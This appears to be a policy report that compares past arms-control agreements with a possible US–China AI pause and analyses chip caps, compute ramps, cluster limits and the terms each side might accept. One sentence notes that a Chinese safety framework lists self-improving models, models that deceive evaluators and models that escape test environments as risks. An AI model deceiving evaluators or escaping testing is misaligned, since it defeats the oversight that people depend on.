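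Since 1992 the United States has observed another moratorium on nuclear testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, it maintains the ability to resume within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, compared with a goal of 90 days in 1959. In May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, saw no need for explosive tests but acknowledged that the president could order them (Salem 2026, *Wright*).

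Ogle's colleagues concluded that readiness lasts only if people and equipment stay busy with related, useful work. If an AI pause allowed inference, engineers would still run large clusters every day to serve customers, so companies would stay ready without any safeguard or dedicated funding.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936

The naval treaty capped its five parties' stocks of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and set rules for replacing them. The caps were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years. After that, a country could replace a ship once it was 20 years old, with one of no more than 35,000 tons.

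The Washington Naval Treaty's tonnage totals did not cover smaller warships. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed in building cruisers. It also let the United States and Japan convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. It capped total carrier tonnage but did not limit improvements in carrier aircraft. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty added totals for smaller ships in the American, British and Japanese navies and extended the battleship-building holiday to the end of 1936.

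Any party could end the Washington Naval Treaty on two years' notice, effective no earlier than 31 December 1936. Japan, which resented its smaller allowance, followed this procedure and gave notice in December 1934. The other navies used the two years to prepare. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired, and three more by the end of July. It had begun only two in the previous 15 years.

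Japan had also been preparing, with designers at work since about the time of the notice on a battleship that would exceed the old limit. The *Yamato*, at more than 60,000 tons almost twice the permitted size, was laid down in November 1937 but did not enter service until December 1941, five years after the treaty ended.

In 1936 Britain, the United States and France agreed to keep limits on the size of individual ships, with clauses that let them build larger ones if a country outside the agreement did so. After Japan refused to disclose its plans, the three raised the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. A similar clause might help in an AI agreement, because it would let the parties respond to a defector without abandoning every rule at once.

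Whether naval tonnage shows catch-up growth is disputed. In one long-run dataset, the US Navy grew from just under 2 million tons in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. People who see overhang here add that aircraft kept improving while the treaties limited ships, so a carrier built in 1943 was far more useful than one built in 1923. On this view, the aircraft resemble AI chips.

The objections are strong. The dataset combines warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserve ships, and some of its figures appear to be wrong by a factor of ten. It shows no similar surge in the other great navies, except perhaps the Italian. Above all, the American expansion came during a world war, and the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, whether or not there had been a treaty.

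The British battleships of 1937 are better evidence, since Britain was still at peace, and they suggest a backlog rather than a leap in capability. The London treaty had postponed replacements that the Washington treaty would have allowed from 1931, so the fleet was ageing and the yards had several years of orders to fill at once. A chip cap could create a similar backlog if it delayed replacements instead of spreading them out.

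### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015

The Iran deal is the closest model for staged terms. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium (about 203 kilograms counting only the uranium in the compound) and to enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power reactors. Weapons need about 90 percent. Iran also cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which it was allowed to use 5,060 for enrichment.

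The negotiators chose these numbers so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months, which would give other governments time to respond. The limits would then have lapsed in steps.

| Approximate years into the deal | What would have lapsed or loosened |
|---|---|
| 8½ | Tighter limits on testing the most advanced centrifuges |
| 10 | Cap of 5,060 working centrifuges |
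| 15 | Caps on the uranium stockpile and its enrichment |
| 20 | Monitoring of centrifuge manufacture |
| 25 | Monitoring of uranium mining and milling |

The inspections would have outlasted the caps, so other governments could still have seen what Iran did after the caps ended. But the time they had to respond would have shrunk on schedule. President Obama conceded in 2015 that Iran's breakout time might fall almost to zero by about the thirteenth year. The limits were due to lift on set dates whether or not Iran had become less dangerous, which is the weakness Finke identifies in fixed dates.

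The schedule never reached that point because the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors were still finding that Iran complied. Iran stayed under the 300-kilogram cap for more than a year afterward. It exceeded the cap in July 2019 and then abandoned the other limits one at a time, describing each step as reversible if the sanctions ended.

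By November 2020 the agency put Iran's stockpile at about 2,440 kilograms of uranium, 12 times the cap. By June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the stockpile had reached about 9,900 kilograms, nearly 49 times the cap. About 440 kilograms of that was enriched to 60 percent. American officials had estimated in 2024 that Iran needed a week or two to make enough material for a bomb.

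The equipment and knowledge that Iran kept under the deal helped it to recover. The deal put surplus centrifuges in sealed storage and did not require Iran to destroy most of them. It also allowed limited research on better centrifuges, which Iran installed in large numbers after 2019. Iran could have shipped its uranium abroad again, as it had in 2015, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned. Knowledge of algorithms would likewise persist after an AI pause.

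The Iran deal's collapse differed from the breakouts that worry AI negotiators. The United States, which left the deal, was not under its caps and had no reason to sprint for a bomb, since it already had thousands. Iran's slow escalation was partly a way to bargain for sanctions relief. Two governments that both feared losing a race to superintelligence would have less reason to go slowly.

### New START, 2011–2026

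New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could have at most 800 launchers, including those not deployed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the negotiators counted reserve launchers to stop either country from quickly expanding its deployed force.

Earlier arms limits did not cover stored warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty did not track or limit a warhead once its owner removed it from a deployed launcher. It also counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* gives totals of about 4,300 warheads for Russia and 3,700 for the United States. Roughly 2,750 Russian and 2,150 American warheads were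 therefore outside the central limit, including some short-range weapons that the treaty did not cover.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many of these warheads each side could add to its deployed forces.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Long for the full American increase, with several years for some silos |
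| Submarines | 400–500 in practice, 800–900 in theory | 200–300 | Many months for the United States |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks for the United States, and relatively quick for Russia |

If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, both arsenals would nearly double. The federation considers that very unlikely, because filling every submarine missile with warheads would leave commanders fewer options for a limited strike, and keeping bombs on parked aircraft would make them more vulnerable to accidents and terrorists.

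New START's end was predictable because the treaty ran for ten years with one possible extension of five, which Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to in early 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the United States then stopped sharing its own. American officials still judged that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. Both sides therefore broadly kept to the limits for three years after data sharing stopped.

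In July 2025 Congress prepared for New START's expiry by providing $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the United States had closed to comply with the treaty. The work was to start after 1 March 2026, which was 24 days after the treaty was due to lapse. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the central limits for one more year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea but never took it up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). His administration wanted a broader agreement that included China.

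New START expired on 5 February 2026. RFE/RL (2026) reported that an American official told a disarmament conference in Geneva the next day that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate. It also reported an understanding that both sides would act responsibly. Days earlier, Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, had warned the Senate that Russia could sprint ahead in loading warheads if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began expanding first, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), both governments seemed poised to deploy more weapons even if they kept talking.

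These statements show intentions, but it is harder to establish how many warheads either side has loaded. Satellites can count silos and submarines but seldom the warheads inside a missile, and the inspections that could have checked have stopped. A government that can't rule out that its rival has added warheads tends to plan for the worst, and may add more itself.

### What finished equipment is worth

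Across the four cases, the speed of the response depended more on how close a country's stock was to being usable than on how large it was.

| What the country had when it decided to act | Time until it could use it |
|---|---|
| Prepared Soviet test sites, 1961 | 2 days after the announcement |
| American bombs stored at bomber bases, 2026 | Days or weeks |
| American tunnels and scientific teams, 1961 | About 2 weeks after the first Soviet test |
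| American warheads for submarines, 2026 | Many months |
| A dispersed American force for Pacific tests, 1961 | More than half a year |
| A Japanese battleship design, 1937 | About 5 years after the treaty ended |

This supports limits on pre-built clusters. Chips in a finished data centre resemble the bombs at the bomber bases, while chips without a data centre resemble the submarine warheads, which are useful only after months of work. The table also suggests that a cap on chips alone, like a cap on deployed warheads alone, would still allow much of the sprint.

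None of the four cases tests a compute ramp. In each, the limits ended because a government left, refused to renew or resumed the restricted activity, not because governments judged that the danger had passed and raised the limits together. Only Iran's deal had a schedule for easing its limits step by step, and it collapsed before the main nuclear limits had begun to lapse. The cases are therefore better evidence of what happens after a collapse or an expiry than after an ending that both sides want.

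### How chips differ from warheads, ships and uranium

An AI chip lasts only a few years, while the naval treaty assumed a battleship would last 20, and enriched uranium lasts for millions. Halting production would therefore shrink the stock of chips, whereas Iran's uranium would have remained until someone shipped it away.

The same fact weakens Plan A's cold storage. The United States can leave warheads in a depot for decades and still count on them as a hedge, provided it maintains them. Chips sealed in 2030 would be a poor hedge by 2035, when a rival might have much faster ones. The parties would have to replace the stored chips regularly, and each exchange would give them a chance to cheat.

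Chips also earn money, while stored warheads do not. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has few civilian uses, so when Iran began making it, other governments could infer Iran's intentions. A new data centre would reveal much less, because it may have been built to serve customers. Limits on chips would also cost both economies far more than limits on warheads did, and the companies that lost business would lobby against them, whereas New START had no comparable commercial opponents.

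The largest difference is that chip stocks grow much faster than warhead reserves. The warhead reserve that New START left uncapped was roughly fixed, and the worst outcome after 15 years was that each side might nearly double its deployed force. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Gan assumes, an uncapped stock of chips would grow about a thousandfold in five years. The United States and Russia could leave their reserves out of the treaty because loading them would take time and could not change the balance very much. The United States and China could not safely treat chips the same way unless they also stopped the stock from growing.

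## Which terms would the United States and China accept?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has proposed an AI pause, and neither appears to have proposed a compute ramp, a stockpile cap, a limit on new clusters or a joint programme of safety research. The terms they would accept can therefore only be inferred from what they have said about slowing AI and from the much fuller record of how they have treated each other over chips.

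### What the leaders have said about slowing down

After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, he gave as his reason that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead by at least a year, and perhaps by two. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added.

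The first remark is a refusal to pause, and the last counts against sharing research. But a long lead would make a pause safer for the United States. By Gan's catch-up formula, a 12-month lead would give the United States roughly two years before China caught up, instead of the baseline's one year, if China relied on copying as heavily as Gan assumes. Trump's objection makes more sense if his government expects to win the race and sees little to gain by stopping it.

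His position is not entirely consistent. In Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, but also said "we have to watch it" about the technology. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. He also leaves office in January 2029, the year the two governments sign their deal in Plan A's scenario. A later administration may take a different position, and at least one member of Congress, the Democrat Yassamin Ansari, already wants to "pause advanced AI development with urgency".

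Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the words of the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Beijing has been less receptive to American companies' calls to slow frontier development. When Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about these calls in September, a spokesman replied that threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

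Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that this was an answer to the framing, "rather than a position on any specific pacing mechanism". He pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had combined his proposal to slow down with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Zhao said Beijing would probably judge such a proposal by "both its safety benefits and its competitive consequences".

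Official Chinese documents nevertheless include the fears that might motivate a pause. A national standards committee's safety framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments as risks, but the framework is only guidance. China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public, and they do not provide for an independent evaluator to remain in a laboratory during training. Neither country has yet created the powers that a pause with foreign inspectors would require.

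So far the two governments have agreed to a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, and an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions. Bessent said the last had nothing to do with the competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

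None of these agreements requires either side to give up chips or admit inspectors. They show that the two governments can agree on a principle when it demands little of them, which is weak evidence about whether they would accept much more demanding terms. Zhao expects practical cooperation to begin with incident reports, uncontrollable agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups.

The next opportunity is the G20 leaders' meeting near Miami on 14 and 15 December. A German investors' article, *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), cites a South China Morning Post report that Trump and Xi will discuss trade, AI regulation and Taiwan. Several parts of their trade truce expire on 10 January, including China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi will probably spend more time on tariffs and minerals than on AI because that deadline is so close.

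### The chip rules of 16 November

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to American AI chips outside China. Chinese companies had been renting such chips in other countries' data centres, which let them use hardware they could not legally import. According to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get approval.

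The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters or parents can qualify for an exemption there, as can certain commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the National Security Council wrote it with the Treasury, which also leads the AI dialogue with Beijing.

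Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. How much China loses will depend on enforcement.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, however, China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, although it could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse.

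Chinese researchers describe this as conditional patience. "We're having some patience for the US," Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, adding that China had many options if it decided to act. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the Shenzhen summit would not alter America's "fundamental choices" about competing with China, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. All three were discussing chip restrictions and trade, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about an AI pause.

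On 30 November China announced licensing requirements for exports of some legged robots and their components, effective 29 December. *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes this as a response in kind to earlier American restrictions on foreign robots.

China can be somewhat patient, partly because it is replacing American chips. Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market this year, according to a forecast in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The foreign share is set to fall to 21 percent, from 34 percent last year. When Washington agreed to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip, Beijing allowed only a few companies to buy it and capped the quantities.

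These market shares are a poor measure of how much computing power China is gaining, because the domestic share rises when imports fall, even if Chinese factories make few chips. Bessent thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind", and Epoch AI's estimate of the memory shortage at Huawei supports this view. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution emphasises China's growing confidence in its own industry. The disagreement matters for a pause because a government that expects to gain ground has less reason to stop the race. Both governments currently seem to expect to gain ground.

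### What ratio would a cap fix?

Under a chip cap, the two governments must settle how much compute each may have relative to the other. Plan A's cold storage keeps the pre-deal balance, with 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. But the balance shifts while the deal lasts, and by 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent.

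Suppose the world has 100 units of compute when the talks begin, split in the same proportions as before the deal. The table compares the results of three simple rules after two years.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current holdings | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 | United States |
| Equal growth rates, with both stocks quadrupling | 320 | 32 | 10 to 1 | United States |
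| Equal ceilings at the American level | 80 | Up to 80 | As low as 1 to 1 | China |

Equal percentage growth would widen the absolute gap from 72 units to 288, while a freeze would keep it at 72. A freeze might be better for China than no agreement, if American companies would otherwise have pulled further ahead. But a Chinese government that trusted its own chip industry would see the freeze as a ban on catching up.

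Equal ceilings would allow China to catch up, but its chip stock would have to grow tenfold, which takes 20 months if the stock doubles every six months and 30 months if it doubles every nine. If Huawei's output stays near a tenth of Nvidia's, China could not approach the ceiling without buying American chips or better chipmaking equipment. Equal ceilings below the American level would also require the United States to dismantle working hardware, which would be half its stock if each country were limited to 40 units.

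Plan A's split falls between these rules. Forethought calculates from the plan's growth rates that total compute would grow 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040. In that case, America's stock would grow about 4,400-fold, or roughly 2.3-fold a year, and China's about 25,000-fold, or roughly 2.75-fold a year. Over the decade, this fairly small annual difference would cut the American advantage from 10:1 to 1.75:1. It would also reduce the two countries' combined share of the world's compute from 88 to 55 percent, so a bargain between them would cover much less of the compute it was meant to control.

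The two countries could dispute China's starting figure. If its 8 units included rented and smuggled chips in the proportions that the Institute for Progress forecast, only about 5 units would be legal hardware on Chinese soil. A freeze that counted only that hardware for China would set the ratio at nearly 17 to 1. China would want to count the compute its companies use, while the United States would prefer to count what they legally own.

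### Why a more equal deal may be shorter

In Gan's analysis, the response window shrinks when the two countries are more alike. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch a halted leader, compared with 12 in the baseline. It can repeat the leader's last six months of progress faster because it has more compute than the leader had then. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either government would pay for.

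Gan reports the ratio of the follower's own research pace to the leader's. Because quadrupling compute only doubles the pace, squaring this ratio gives the follower's research compute as a share of the leader's.

| Follower's research compute relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month at which both sides would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (baseline) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
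| 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | No agreement possible |
| 100% | 4.4 | No agreement possible |

Under Plan A's pre-deal shares, China has 10 percent as much compute as America, which puts the last date between month 2.5 and month 8. Under its 2040 shares, China has 57 percent as much, and monitoring could not support an agreement. This comparison assumes that both countries devote the same proportion of their chips to research and use them equally well. Chinese laboratories may get less from each chip, which would move China up the table. Plan A also relies more on the threat of destruction than on the kind of monitoring that Gan models.

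Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement begin even if the follower had as much compute as the leader, but Gan's equations imply that it would last only about five months.

If the two countries were equal in capability as well, a secret advance would put the cheating country ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. An agreement would then depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress were enough, the two countries could not reach an agreement. If the lead had to be worth nine months, they would comply until month 5.7, and if it had to be worth a year, until month 12.4.

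These results suggest that terms more attractive to the follower can shorten the agreement, because extra chips for the follower cut the time the leader has to respond. A freeze would weaken this effect. If research capacity stopped growing, a follower with half the leader's compute and no help from copying would need about 7.2 months to catch up, by the same equations. That lead time would not shrink, and it is slightly above the 6.89 months that cooperation requires. The United States could therefore offer China a better ratio under a real cap than in a pause that let both stocks grow.

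Gan also varies the share of control over advanced AI that each side expects to get from a race. If the leader expects 55 percent rather than half, the agreement lasts until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. It lasts until month 2.9 if the leader expects 60 percent, and until month 25.7 if the leader expects 45 percent. A follower that expects a smaller share gains less from cooperating, so a successful breakout tempts it more.

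More chips for China would shorten the response window, but a larger share of what advanced AI eventually produces would make China less inclined to cheat. Negotiators might therefore do better to offer a larger share without more chips, for example through guaranteed access to the most capable approved models or a fixed share of the revenue from them. Such promises would mean little to Beijing if Washington could cancel them after reaching superintelligence.

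### What parity would buy, and what it would risk

Forethought raises the opposite worry, that Plan A would leave China too strong if the deal failed. China is now well behind in both compute and algorithms, but under the plan it would nearly catch up. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would enter the race in a much better position than it is in today.

Destroying the chips would restore the old imbalance in chips, but China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought thinks China's industrial strength could then make it dominant, and fears that this would end in a single global dictator. It does not consider this objection decisive, because it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of dictatorship. It would like versions of the plan that better preserve the present balance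 of power.

China would be less willing to accept a version that preserved the balance. It has a stronger reason to refuse a smaller allowance than Japan had under the naval treaty, because it would be giving up a chip industry it is still building. If it expects that industry to succeed, it would lose little by waiting.

Plan A's combination of a generous share during the deal and small reserves after it also has some logic. China would lose most of its relative position if the deal ended in destruction, which gives it a strong reason not to provoke a breakdown. The United States would lose less, so it could press harder in disputes. A Chinese negotiator would notice this and might ask for larger reserves. Each increase would make the deal fairer to China but bring back Forethought's worry.

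### Export controls in the bargain

At talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to the removal of American chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials. They did not do so at the September 2026 summit. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the American side had excluded national security controls from the talks, and China's list of results did not mention them. Beijing probably still cared about the controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, thought both sides had to avoid appearing to concede anything, and warned that new controls would bring retaliation.

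Governments may not be able to trade chip controls at all. The Business Times opinion article *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that the two countries can exchange tariffs and rare earths but not AI capability, because both think it determines their relative power. But a cap would change the bargain, because if every imported chip counted towards China's limit, imports would no longer increase the total that China could hold. American officials might also prefer declared Nvidia chips with known serial numbers to Huawei chips from factories they could not inspect.

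An offer from Washington of more H200s would be worth little to China, since Beijing already restricts purchases. Permission to rent compute abroad would be worth more. It would also be less risky for the United States, because a host government or cloud company could cut off Chinese users as soon as a breakout was discovered. The November rule withdrew this option or made it subject to licences. But renting chips would leave China dependent on foreigners, and its drive for self-reliance is meant to end that dependence.

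Access to chipmaking equipment would be the most valuable concession to China and also the most dangerous, because the machines would help China expand its chip stock quickly if the cap collapsed. The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to align more closely with American limits on selling such equipment, including some of ASML's older lithography machines. Dropping the bill could be a useful offer.

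Gan's results suggest that the United States might also accept more Chinese chips in return for strict limits on copying its models, and still have a longer response window. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost, and distillation may be harder to police than chip sales.

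Each side would have to believe the other's promises. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington refrained from new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials complained that the minerals were arriving too slowly. China then accused Washington of breaking the leaders' understandings with the November rule, which Zhou Mi attributed to American agencies having "different practices". A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether a promise on chips would bind other agencies or the next president.

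Neither government walked away from the truce, partly because each can hurt the other. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which goes into chips and military equipment. Under an AI agreement, the two countries could restrict mineral and chip exports to punish minor violations, a much milder penalty than destroying data centres. But this dependence also means a dispute over minerals could end the pause.

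### What each side might want from the four terms

Neither government has commented on the four terms, so the judgements below are inferences from their interests and recent behaviour. The table shows what each side would probably ask for in return for accepting them.

| Term | Likely American demand | Likely Chinese demand |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ramp | Automatic increases that China cannot block | A veto on each increase, or enough chips to keep up with it |
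| Stockpile cap | A full count of smuggled and military chips, and inspection of Chinese chip factories | A rising allowance and relief from export controls |
| Cluster limits | Checks on military sites and on how fast China can build | Permission to replace rented foreign compute at home |
| Shared safety research | Protection for training methods and limits on distillation | Equal standing in the work and some relief on chips |

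**A compute ramp.** Both governments would need a way out of a pause, so they should accept a ramp in principle more easily than a stockpile cap. The United States would gain an orderly return to larger training runs, where its bigger chip fleet would be an advantage again. It would fear getting stuck at a low compute limit while China caught up in algorithms.

China would gain most from the early stages. Under the looser of the proposed limits on processing speed, a single training run could use roughly 100,000 H100s. China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 would amount to 19 clusters of that size, though the chips are spread among many owners, who use them to serve customers. While that limit applied, American companies could do more training runs than Chinese companies, but not larger ones. China would worry more about the later stages, when the limit rose past what its own chip factories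 could support.

**A stockpile cap** does the most to stop the response window from shrinking, but it is probably the hardest term to agree on. The United States would gain inspections of Chinese data centres and a halt to China's expansion, but it would give up growth that its government regards as a defence. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to protect the country from dangerous Chinese models. A cap would also be very unpopular with chip companies and their customers.

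China would benefit from a cap because it would stop an American expansion that China probably cannot match soon. But it would fear permanent inferiority, enforced by foreign inspectors in the factories it built to escape foreign control. A freeze would be the simplest cap to write, while equal ceilings would be the easiest for Beijing to defend at home. A compromise might hold the American chip stock steady and let China's rise to an agreed fraction of it. By Gan's numbers, that fraction would have to stay below roughly half, and the United States would probably insist on much less.

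**Limits on new clusters.** Both sides could verify these limits fairly easily by satellite. The United States would gain more time to respond if the deal collapsed, but its companies would lose more planned construction than Chinese companies would. It would also worry about what would happen when building resumed, because China leads in electricity and power plants, and its companies shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026. Most of these robots now go to researchers, but if later models could build data centres, a construction freeze would slow China much less than the United States.

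China has a more immediate fear. If the November rule takes away much of its rented compute, China will need new data centres at home, and a halt to construction soon after would make the loss permanent. China might accept the halt if it could first replace the lost compute, or if Washington restored access to foreign data centres under inspection.

**Shared safety research.** The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected is the closest either government has come to any of the terms. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that advances in the technology would require new areas of risk management. The United States would gain safer Chinese models, and China would gain knowledge and recognition as an equal partner.

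The more useful versions would meet stronger resistance. Matching research effort would require inspectors to see what each country's laboratories do, and publishing training methods would give away much of the lead that Trump says he wants to keep. China might not object to openness in principle, since it would learn more than it revealed. But it probably fears that Washington would use safety inspections to map its laboratories and chips, and then tighten export controls.
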